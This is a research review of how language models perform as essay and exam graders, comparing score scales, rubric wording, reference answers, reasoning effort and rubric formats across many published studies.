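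Corsi and colleagues found that including base rates in the prompt had a significant effect only for Claude. Claude's two worst results both came from prompts without base rates, so including them may have helped, but two extremes picked from 81 combinations are weak evidence.

Showing the models human marks did not stop them from crowding their own marks together either. Kay and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. The rubric allowed only marks ending in 2, 5 or 8, so each ten-mark band had three possible marks. The models marked the essays under four conditions, two of which supplied human marks, one with the markers' feedback and one without. In all four, the standard deviation of the models' overall marks was 1.5 to 4.5 marks smaller than that of the human ones.

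The crowding was worst when a model marked essay after essay in one chat with only the rubric. This reduced the standard deviation on the individual criteria by 5.3 marks for ChatGPT-4o and 5.8 for GPT-5.1. The reduction was 4.0 to 4.7 marks in the conditions with human marks, and 2.9 and 3.5 when the model had just the essay and rubric, without a running sequence. Earlier marks in the chat may have pulled later ones towards them, as an irrelevant prior score did for GPT-4.1, so starting a new chat for each essay is a simple precaution.

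#### Marked examples

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 55 scripts from Durham University, each containing five short physics essays, under the standard UK bands. One prompt included five other complete scripts with their marks, chosen to range from near the bottom of the human marks to near the top.

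| | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Models, no marking guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Models, with marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| Models, with guidance and marked scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 |

Without the marked scripts, the models marked harshly and spread their marks more widely than people did, so models do not always crowd their marks together. With the scripts, the mean absolute error of the five models' average fell from 13.4 marks to 3.2, but the models' marks became less spread out than the human marks. The rank correlation with the human average stayed close to zero throughout.

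The error of 3.2 marks is smaller than the average difference of 6.8 between human markers, but larger than the error of a little over 2 that would have come from giving every script 66. That constant mark would have done well because the markers barely agreed on how to rank the essays (average correlation 0.05), so averaging their five marks leaves a standard deviation of only about 2.7. The examples taught the models roughly where the marks fall, but the human marks are too inconsistent to show whether the models also learned to recognise a better essay.

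Examples had a larger effect in a clinical study where the scores had more definite meanings. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 scored 597 clock drawings from a common screening test for cognitive impairment, with about 100 drawings at each human score from 0 to 5. The prompt described every score level and did not allow GPT-5 to explain its scores.

Of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0, GPT-5 gave 57 a score of 1, and of the 100 they had scored 5, it gave 60 a score of 4. To correct this, the team tried adding 30 scored drawings, five for each level, and separately tried removing the medical terms from the prompt in case they were making the model cautious.

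| Prompt | Mean absolute error | Correct when the human score was 0 | Correct when the human score was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| With 30 scored examples | 0.56 | 41% | 52% |
| Without medical terms | 0.82 | 37% | 5% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the crowding to a built-in tendency to avoid extreme scores. At the top of the scale, their results also fit the simpler explanation that GPT-5 used the top score but couldn't identify which drawings deserved it. With the original prompt, it gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that people had scored 4, and to only 22 of those they had scored 5. The prompt described a 4 as "reasonably accurate" and a 5 as an "accurate depiction", which barely distinguishes them, and the examples may have worked by showing the difference. Every prompt forbade an explanation, so the study didn't test whether a justification would have helped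 too.

#### Adjusting the marks afterwards

Newer models still crowd their scores into a narrow part of the scale. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026), 18 open models scored 1,000 American school essays from 1 to 6, using a prompt that contained the official rubric. Of the models' scores, 97% were 2, 3 or 4, compared with 85% of the scores people gave. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6.

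Rangel and Davalos then tried to correct the scores without changing the prompt. They used 100 essays with human scores to find where each human score began on the model's scale, and applied those cut-points to the other essays. This lowered the best single model's weighted kappa from 0.604 to 0.538. Cut-points can't separate essays that deserve a 4, a 5 or a 6 if the model gives them all a 4.

Combining the average of three models' scores with essay length raised kappa to 0.758, about the level of agreement between human markers. Much of that agreement came from length, which gave a kappa of 0.688 by itself. Adding length is unlikely to help with the UK psychology essays, where OpRaise found almost no relationship between length and the human marks.

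Percentage marks are easier to stretch than a six-point scale because a grader can use many more values. But stretching increases the error when the grader ranks essays only moderately well. In the earlier example, where the correlation was 0.5, restoring the full human spread raised the error from 8.7 marks to 10. A university that mainly wants small errors would leave the marks bunched together, but if it needs the grader to award a realistic number of Firsts, it would have to stretch them, and some of those Firsts would go to the wrong essays.

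## Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and how score levels are labelled

A prompt designer could ask for marks on a different scale instead of stretching them afterwards. A designer who needs percentages could ask for scores out of 5 and multiply by 20, but that only works if the model uses the 0–5 and 0–100 scales in the same way.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve graduate students score the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Fractions were allowed on all three, so a rater could give 3.7 out of 5 as well as 74 out of 100, and almost nothing changed except the numeric range. The human comparison covered 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave scores without explanations and ran without built-in reasoning.

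The team averaged the twelve human scores for each item, averaged the six models' scores, and calculated the intraclass correlation between the two averages. They also divided the mean absolute error by the length of the scale, $R$, so that errors on different scales are comparable:

$$\text{normalised error} = \frac{1}{R} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\bar g_i - \bar h_i|$$

In the table, the first two rows show how reliable each group's average was, and the third shows how well the two averages agreed.

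| Measure | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the human panel | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the model panel | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Agreement of models with humans | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Normalised error | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.115 |

Human agreement was highest on 0–5 and lowest on 0–10, but the differences are small. In percentage terms, the average error was 11.1 marks on the best scale and 12.2 on the worst. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with 150 items, a rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the results for both other scales. The difference between scales is probably less uncertain than that, because the same items were used for each scale. Gemini's agreement with people on 0–100 rose from 0.704 to 0.784 when the team changed the temperature from 0.7 to 1, which is a larger change than the gap between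 the best and worst scales.

The students may account for part of the dip on 0–10, because they scored the items again on each scale, so the human standard changed too. The reliability of the six men's scores fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while the reliability of the six women's scores barely changed. The models' agreement with the men fell by 0.088, and with the women by 0.026. Comparing the models' scores on every scale with one fixed set of human marks would have avoided this problem.

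The best scale also differed by benchmark. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the models' average and the human average.

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
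| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

Each benchmark had only 25 items, so some of these rankings could easily be due to chance. The task mattered much more than the scale, partly because the intraclass correlation depends on how much the items vary. On 0–5, MT-Bench had the lowest correlation of the six but also the smallest normalised error (0.085), probably because the answers were so close in quality that even small errors could hide the differences between them. Essays are more like summaries and chatbot answers than like pairs of sentences, so the pooled figure of 0.853 is probably too high an estimate for essay marking.

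### Why a model's scores don't simply rescale

Any score $s$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ can be converted to a common range of 0 to 1:

$$z = \frac{s-a}{b-a}$$

If a model first judged an item's quality and then expressed that judgement on the requested scale, its converted score $z$ would be the same on all three scales. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested this by comparing each model's converted scores across the scales for all 5,497 of their items. The average intraclass correlation was 0.958 for moral choices and 0.949 for toxicity, but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. For summaries, the correlation ranged from 0.597 for Mistral 7B to 0.895 for Gemini.

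One likely reason is that models give some numbers much more often than others. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, collected 64,000 scores from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a scale of 1 to 100. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than numbers such as 92, and hardly ever went below 60. Such a model might give a mediocre summary 3 out of 5 but 75 out of 100, where simple rescaling would give 60. This bias can affect scores more when several are defensible, as with a summary, than when two sentences clearly mean the same thing and belong near the top of any scale.

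The correlation of 0.740 for MT-Bench probably exaggerates the effect of the scale, though. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so their scores would have varied somewhat even if they had used the same scale twice. The narrow range of quality in the benchmark lowers the correlation further.

These habits can persist even with a detailed rubric. Akarajaradwong and colleagues' study of Thai bar examination answers used official score bands on a scale up to 10, with half marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 still gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Its justifications were coherent legal analyses, so a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the scores.

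Newer models also change their scores when the scale changes. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models from 2026 rate texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales. Changing only the range moved a text's score by an average of 9.8% of the scale and moved 18.2% of texts into a different third of the scale. The average shift was 12.8% when the models had to use whole numbers and 6.8% when they could use fractions. Rounding explains some of that difference, since a three-point scale has no whole number between the middle and the top.

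Jo and colleagues also added a rubric that split each quality into several dimensions, and it made almost no difference to these shifts. But every prompt already defined the low end, middle and high end of the scale, so the rubric was more like a list of criteria than a set of descriptions for score bands.

### Is a finer scale better?

Results from other experiments differ on which scale is best. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate news summaries in whole numbers, and the rank correlation with experts was 0.339 on 1–5, 0.428 on 1–10 and 0.383 on 1–100. After they averaged ten runs per summary, the correlations were 0.397, 0.389 and 0.379. The wider scales had probably helped by reducing ties, which averaging also does. Allowing fractions reduces ties too, which may explain why 0–10 had no such advantage in the three-scale comparison.

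Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on sentiment and toxicity. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points on the finer scales (0–1 with decimals, and 0–100) and 0.55 on the coarser ones (1–7 and −3 to 3). The coarser scales allowed only whole numbers, while the human scores were averages, so rounding alone would have given even a perfect grader an average error of about a quarter of a point. The models also overrated toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero looks like "neutral" instead of a midpoint.

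The scale also changed how the models ranked. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale. A model chosen for its results on one scale may therefore be the wrong choice for another.

Exact agreement is a misleading way to compare scales, because graders match more often by chance when they have fewer scores to choose from. For example, in a small check in *PersistBench* (2026), three models gave identical scores to 40% of 30 samples on a five-point rubric and 13.3% on a ten-point one. Grouping neighbouring scores together raised agreement to 70% and 63.3%, respectively.

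### The order and labels of score levels

Ideally, a level's label and its place in the list would not affect the score, since neither describes the work being graded. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether they do affect it, using five models. Their prompt described every level from 1 to 5 and asked for detailed feedback before the score. The standard version listed the levels from lowest to highest, labelled them with ordinary numerals and included no reference answer.

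The team then reversed or shuffled the levels, replaced the numbers with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer with a score. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on the 2,780 answers from BIGGEN-Bench.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level first | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
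| Random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer labelled 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

Most of the score changes were small. When the order was reversed, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by an average of 1.2 levels. The team ran the models at temperature zero, so ordinary variation between runs should explain few of the changes. But they didn't test a neutral edit for comparison, such as an extra line break. Choi and colleagues found that trivial edits like this can alter scores, so some of the changes may have little to do with order or labels.

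Changing the order or labels affected individual scores much more than overall agreement with human scores. On BIGGEN-Bench, a model's rank correlation with human scores never changed by more than about 0.03. An AI developer comparing averages over thousands of answers might not notice the difference, but it could still matter to a student whose grade changed.

Adding a reference answer had the largest effect for four of the five models, but it also gives the grader new information, so not all of the effect is bias. A reference answer labelled 5 consistently produced some of the highest correlations with human scores. When the label was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give scores close to that label.

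Li, Dou and colleagues advise designers to use a strong model and, if they include a reference answer, to choose one that deserves full marks. They also recommend trying unconventional formats, such as listing the highest level first or using letters, but their evidence for these is weaker. Listing the highest level first raised the correlation with human scores for all five models on BIGGEN-Bench, but for only three on FLASK, the other dataset with human scores. On both datasets, letters raised the correlation slightly for DeepSeek-V3 but lowered it for Qwen3-8B. The team advises against a random order, although it gave GPT-4o its highest correlation on BIGGEN-Bench.

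Replacing numbers with words may affect scores more than changing the numeric range does. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, found that five older models' scores on a 1–5 scale agreed better with their scores on a 1–10 scale than with their ratings on a five-step verbal scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree".

The best order for the score levels probably varies because models favour different positions in the list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) rotated the five levels so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A model with no positional preference would choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often than the last (27.8% against 16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B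 was nearly even.

Telling the models to ignore the order had almost no effect, and writing the levels as prose instead of a list made the bias about a fifth stronger. Adding worked reference points for both ends of the scale weakened it by about a third. Averaging scores over several random orders improved agreement with human scores mainly for strongly biased models, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten. This is consistent with the advice against a random order, because a single random order can bias a model towards the wrong score, but the biases from several orders tend to cancel out.

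### Asking for percentages

A 0–100 scale without descriptions doesn't specify a marking standard. A mark of 65% is good at a British university but close to failing in many American courses, and a model's training data probably includes plenty of both systems. Describing the grade bands can make clear which system applies. Describing only the two ends, which worked for GPT-4o on a five-point scale, would leave the British pass mark and class boundaries undefined.

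Neither the three-scale comparison nor the study of order and labels compared a 0–100 scale with described score ranges to one without them. Li, Zhao and colleagues included ranges labelled from "Poor" to "Excellent" in their MT-Bench prompt, but didn't try the prompt without them. Li, Dou and colleagues used a five-point scale with the same level descriptions throughout.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff came closer, because their longest prompt described the main points on each scale, including 0–100. Averaged over the four scales, agreement with people on toxicity rose from an alpha of 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest, while agreement on sentiment stayed at about 0.96. The longest prompt also added examples and reasoning steps, so the descriptions may not have caused the gain.

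The small advantage of 0–5 over 0–100 is a poor reason to collect scores out of 5 and multiply by 20. A score of 3.5 would become 70, the lowest first-class mark, even if the model used 3.5 for work that was only "fairly good". A proper conversion would need cut-points based on human marks, like those Rangel and Davalos tried.

A university that asks for percentages directly can still test whether the order of its bands affects the scores. The sample history prompt lists the highest band first, which could raise the scores from a model like GPT-OSS-20B and lower those from one like Gemma 3 27B. Having the model mark a few dozen essays with the bands in each order would reveal any large effect. The model would also need to mark them twice in the same order, to show how much its scores vary between runs.

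## Score inflation when criteria and reference answers are removed

A grader can be too generous because it doesn't know the right answer. If a geography question asks which river flooded and a student names the wrong one in a fluent paragraph, a grader without the official answer may well give full marks. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested what happens when graders lose the criteria and then the official answer too, using questions from three national examinations in Taiwan.

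### Blank sheets and official answers as checks

The experiment used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects, worth between 1 and 25 points. They called for short answers, essays, mathematical arguments and drawings, which the models described in words. A stronger model had extracted each question's official answer from the published papers, along with any criteria and levels. Lin's "rubric" covers all of these, including the reference answer.

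GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. These six configurations then graded all six sets of answers, a set of blank answers and a set of official answers three times each, producing 3,456 grades.

The blank answers got zero all 432 times. The official answers, which existed for 16 of the questions, averaged 99.0% of full marks. Three of their 288 grades were below 90%. All three were zeros, and in each case the same grader gave the same answer full marks on its other two attempts.

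These checks take little work to run, and they would expose a grader that gives marks to empty pages or never gives full marks. But the second check is easy to pass when the official answer is in the prompt, because the grader only has to match two texts. Both checks also test only the ends of the scale, so a grader could pass them and still give 70 to every essay that deserves 55.

Human marks would reveal that kind of error, but no human marked these answers, so Lin can measure inflation only against the scores the graders gave when they had the full rubric.

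### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

For the removal test, the six configurations regraded answers to 12 of the questions under two reduced prompts. The first prompt kept the official answer but dropped the criteria and levels. The second also dropped the official answer, leaving only the question and the answer to be graded.

| In the prompt | Agreement among graders (intraclass correlation) | Rise in average score | Spread between answers |
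|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria, levels and official answer | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

On a 100-mark scale, the rises are 1.6 and 7.4 marks. Across all 24 questions, the models' answers already averaged about 87% of full marks, so there was little room for scores to rise. Weaker answers from students could gain more.

The spread column measures discrimination. It is the median across only five questions, those on which the models' answers clearly differed. When the graders had neither the criteria nor the official answer, a mathematics question and a civics question kept all of their spread, probably because the graders could work out the answers themselves. Questions that graders could check only against the official answer kept 30% to 36% of theirs.

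Part of the fall in agreement comes from this loss of spread. If the spread shrinks to a fraction $d$ of its former size and the graders disagree as much as before, the intraclass correlation changes from $\rho$ to

$$\rho' = \frac{d^2\rho}{d^2\rho + 1 - \rho}$$

With $d = 0.68$ and $\rho = 0.880$, that gives about 0.77. The actual figure of 0.628 suggests that the graders also disagreed more, but this calculation is rough because the correlation also reflects differences between questions.

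Measuring repeatability does not reveal this problem. In the main experiment, six questions, mostly writing tasks, had no published criteria. The graders gave nearly the same mark to every answer to these questions, and their scores varied less from run to run than on any other group of questions.

### Does the official answer do nearly all the work?

Lin concludes that it does, but the test can't show this because no grader had the criteria without the official answer. Criteria often contain much of the answer, as in "two points for naming the river and one for the year". They made no difference when graders also had the official answer, but criteria alone might have worked just as well as the official answer.

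Yamauchi and colleagues tested criteria without a reference answer on BIGGEN-Bench. Removing the specific criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human scores more than removing the reference answer did. Lin measured agreement among models instead, so the two results don't directly conflict. The tasks also differ. An official answer gives a grader most of what it needs to judge a response to a factual question, but a good response to an open task can look quite different from the reference.

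Law exams seem closer to BIGGEN-Bench in this respect. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of legal grading, describes a study of German exams in which a grading scheme raised GPT-5's agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and providing both raised it most. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so the result may not apply to the next version of a model.

Lin's test also shows very little about essays. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so removing their criteria left the graders with neither criteria nor a reference answer. The six models' essays scored within 0.04 of each other under every prompt, either because they were equally good or because the graders couldn't tell them apart.

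The study also can't show whether a justification prevents inflation. Lin says the graders assigned a level to each criterion but doesn't say whether they wrote reasons, or whether any reasons came before the scores. Both models reason before they answer, so they may have worked through the criteria even if they returned only scores.

### The same removal with human marks

*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a university computer vision exam taken by 570 students. Two people had marked every script out of 35, and their marks differed by an average of 2.61. The full prompt contained a rubric, a reference solution, marking guidelines and a breakdown of the marks. The table shows the results of changing one part of the setup for Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model.

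| Change | Mean bias | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.78 | 3.34 |
| No reference solution | +3.30 | 4.13 |
| No guidelines | −1.42 | 3.34 |
| No breakdown of marks | −1.45 | 3.22 |
| Built-in reasoning switched on | −0.15 | 2.05 |

Removing the reference solution raised the average mark by about 5 points out of 35, or 15% of full marks, even though the rubric stayed in the prompt. This supports Lin's finding that graders become more generous without the official answer. The inflation here is measured relative to human marks.

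A stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the work of about 100 of the students. Its bias rose from −0.18 to +0.71 without the reference solution and to +0.79 without the guidelines, so for this model the guidelines mattered just as much as the reference solution.

A reference solution can also make a grader too harsh. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B marked the students 7.35 points too low on average, and removing the solution cut its average error by 3.12 points. In its written reasons, it often penalised valid differences from the solution, such as different variable names. On a second exam, removing the solution made almost no difference to this model's grading.

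A model can seriously inflate scores even when it has both criteria and a reference answer. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet gave three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 marks out of 100. The official committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with marks between 8 and 37.

### Reasoning effort

Higher reasoning effort helped GPT-5.6 Luna much more when it answered Lin's questions than when it graded answers to them. Its own exam score rose from 0.790 of full marks at low effort to 0.934 at high effort. When the two models graded with the full rubric, changing the effort changed the average scores they gave by at most 0.006.

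Higher effort made the grading more repeatable. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort. For Sonnet 5, it fell from 0.038 to 0.026. Lin points out that the extra variation at low effort centres on the same score, so it matters little to a developer averaging over many questions. But a student whose essay Luna grades once at low effort could easily gain or lose 8 marks out of 100 by chance.

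Reasoning effort began to affect the scores when the graders had neither the criteria nor the official answer. Luna's scores then differed from the full-rubric consensus by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. Extra reasoning helped when the grader had to work out the answer itself, as written reasons did on EvalBiasBench.

More expensive graders made no difference either. Scores from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were as close to the cheaper graders' average as the cheaper graders' scores were to each other, though this agreement doesn't show that any of the scores were right.

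Lin compared different amounts of reasoning but did not compare reasoning with no reasoning. Turning on built-in reasoning cut Flash-Lite's error from 3.34 points to 2.05, even though the prompt already contained the reference solution and all the criteria. Gemini 3 Flash, which was already much more accurate, did not improve. So a grader with a full rubric may need some reasoning, but there is little evidence that it needs a lot.

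### When graders mark too harshly

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* shows that graders with less guidance are not always more generous. Five open models scored three large collections of essays with two prompts. The short prompt gave only the scale and the names of the traits to score, such as grammar and cohesion. The long prompt added the full guidelines for each score. American school essays received a single overall score, so their short prompt gave only the scale.

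The table shows the mean bias against human scores, first with the short prompt and then with the full guidelines.

| Model | American school essays (1–6) | ELLIPSE, English learners (1–5) | DREsS, English learners (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.66 → −0.44 | −1.04 → −1.16 | −0.64 → −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.39 → −0.05 | −0.66 → −0.83 | −0.19 → −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.62 → −0.34 | −1.06 → −1.04 | −0.39 → −0.60 |
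| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.45 → −1.11 | −1.39 → −1.27 | −1.11 → −1.29 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −1.47 → −0.68 | −1.57 → −1.49 | −1.33 → −1.49 |

All 30 averages are below the human scores. With the guidelines, every model scored the American essays higher and the DREsS essays lower, while results on ELLIPSE were mixed. So removing criteria from an essay prompt can lower scores as well as raise them.

An essay has no single correct answer, so without guidelines a grader's scores depend on whatever standard it learned in training, which may be stricter than the human one. On ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B was about one point too harsh on grammar with either prompt, but only 0.12 points too harsh on cohesion with the short prompt. The prompts didn't mention that the writers were still learning English, and the paper suggests that the models may have judged them by native-speaker standards. Adding a sentence about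 who wrote the essays might therefore reduce the bias more than longer level descriptions would, although the study didn't test this.

None of the models had to justify a score before giving it, and the paper leaves that to future work.

An instruction to be strict can increase grading error far more than missing criteria do. Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble that told the models to award the minimum defensible score and "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." The average error rose to at least 8 points out of 35 for 14 of 17 open models, and three of them gave almost every student zero. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also became harsher, but much less so.

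The written reasons did not always match these scores. In two runs that the team checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros on the first question came with reasons that listed partial credit. In one case, the reasons listed 10 out of 12 points, but the score was zero.

### Which way the error goes

Removing the official answer usually raises scores on questions with a definite answer. On essays, scores can be too high or too low, depending on the model, the exam, the prompt and the quality of the work.

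Even with the same prompt, the average bias of Rangel and Davalos's 18 models ranged from −0.49 to +0.28 points on the six-point scale, and 12 of them scored lower than the human graders. Two versions of DeepSeek-V4 had biases of −0.04 and +0.28. A new version of a model can also be more or less severe than the old one. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of versions and found that severity changed in every pair, by up to 133 points on a Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000.

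The same model can score one exam too low and another too high. With the same neutral instructions, GPT-5.5 marked Habibullah and colleagues' computer vision exam 1.65 points too low and their machine learning exam 1.23 points too high.

Bias can differ between studies even on the same collection of essays. For GPT-OSS-20B on the American school essays, Rangel and Davalos found a kappa of 0.268, almost the same as the 0.261 in the earlier study with full guidelines, but their bias was −0.49, compared with −1.11. Both prompts included the official rubric, but their wording and output formats differed, so a published bias figure is a poor predictor of the bias another prompt will produce.

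The quality of the work matters too, because crowded scores are too high for weak work and too low for strong work, as with the UK psychology essays. Suppose a grader's average score for work with human mark $h$ is $a + kh$, with $k$ below 1. Its average error is then

$$(a + kh) - h = a - (1-k)h$$

Rangel and Davalos's models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. A straight line between those points has intercept $a = 1.78$ and slope $k = 0.37$. On that line, a class whose true average was 2 would get about half a point too much, and one whose average was 4 would get about three-quarters of a point too little. The same grader could therefore seem generous to one teacher and harsh to another, depending on how well their classes write.

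In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), models graded Estonian school-leaving essays about as accurately as human raters and stayed within the range of human scores, so models do not have to score a national exam far too high or far too low.

A small set of human-marked essays can reveal a large bias. In the study of the three essay collections, five essays were usually enough to detect the harsh marking on ELLIPSE. Smaller biases required far more essays, with one of the smallest requiring 1,460. The sample should include both weak and strong work.

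## Bullet-point criteria against a single rubric

The sample history prompt lists three criteria as bullet points but asks for only one mark. A designer could instead ask for a score on each criterion and add them up, either in one response or in a separate call to the model for each criterion. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of using a rubric:

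- Single rubric: the model reads the whole rubric, with a description of every score, and gives one overall score in one call.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules, worked examples and a required justification. The grader then uses the new version.
- List of items: the grader checks one required item per call and answers yes or no, and the software counts the yeses.
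- Criteria decomposition: a model turns the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria. The grader scores each subcriterion, and the software combines the scores using weights that gave the lowest error on practice examples.
- Prompt optimisation: a program called DSPy tries different instructions and examples and keeps the version with the lowest error on practice examples.

Experts had already scored all four datasets. PERSUADE has 235 argumentative essays by students in grades 6 to 12, scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench has 596 AI responses to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 for how fully the AI complied. BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialist biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. TwistDNA has records of AI agents attempting a laboratory ordering task, scored from 0 to 6.

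The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. All five are now old. Dev and colleagues left out reasoning models because they cost more, take longer and often don't allow a temperature of zero. So the results may not apply to a current model that works through the criteria before it answers.

### One score or several

The table shows each model's mean absolute error as a percentage of the scale, first with the single rubric and then with separately scored criteria. The separate scores come from the tree for PERSUADE and HarmBench and from the list of items for the other two.

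| Model | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 → 13.6 | 9.8 → 23.5 | 12.0 → 14.4 | 3.8 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 → 14.2 | 11.4 → 21.8 | 15.2 → 13.6 | 4.1 → 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 → 15.5 | 10.5 → 19.6 | 13.1 → 14.6 | 4.5 → 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 → 16.7 | 14.6 → 25.1 | 17.5 → 14.8 | 10.5 → 13.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 → 18.0 | 13.3 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 15.5 | 6.0 → 8.1 |

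Scoring the criteria separately increased the error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. Some differences are small enough to be due to chance, but those on HarmBench are not. The single rubric for the essays also covered argument, organisation, language and grammar at every score level, so the result is evidence against scoring criteria separately, not against including them in the prompt.

All three improvements came from the smaller models on BioTAQ, and Claude's is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt, but that doesn't explain why the same models did worse with separate items on TwistDNA. Another possible reason is that BioTAQ's rubric gives one point for each item, so counting items matches how the experts reached their totals.

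In HarmBench, by contrast, if a request asks for code, a response without any code doesn't count as compliance, whatever else it contains. A weighted sum can't enforce that rule, because good scores on other subcriteria can make up for the missing code. This may be why the tree did so badly on HarmBench.

### What the headline gain compares

RAND's main result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but neither figure comes from comparing it with another prompt.

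The 9-point gain is on TwistDNA, where GPT-4.1 had an error of 3.8% and GPT-4.1 nano, a smaller model, had 12.9%. Both used the single rubric. The 25-point gain is on HarmBench, where GPT-4.1 had an error of 9.8% and Prometheus 1, an older open model trained for grading, had 34.6%. Prometheus also used the single rubric, with some extra formatting instructions. The headline gains therefore come mostly from using a better model. The evidence for the single rubric is in the comparisons within each model, where it beat separate scores on the essays by 0.2 to 4.4 points.

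### Rewriting and optimising the prompt

The next table gives the errors for the other two methods, with the rewritten rubric first and the optimised prompt second.

| Model | PERSUADE | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.1 / 20.2 | 43.6 / 46.9 | 12.9 / 12.2 | 13.3 / 18.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 31.9 | 43.6 / 11.6 | 19.2 / 21.3 | 4.5 / 18.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 / 33.3 | 52.4 / 13.8 | 14.9 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 18.8 |
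| GPT-4o mini | 15.2 / 30.0 | 43.7 / 14.9 | 18.4 / 20.4 | 21.4 / 19.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.7 / 13.7 | 43.7 / 15.3 | 25.8 / 25.1 | 5.2 / 18.8 |

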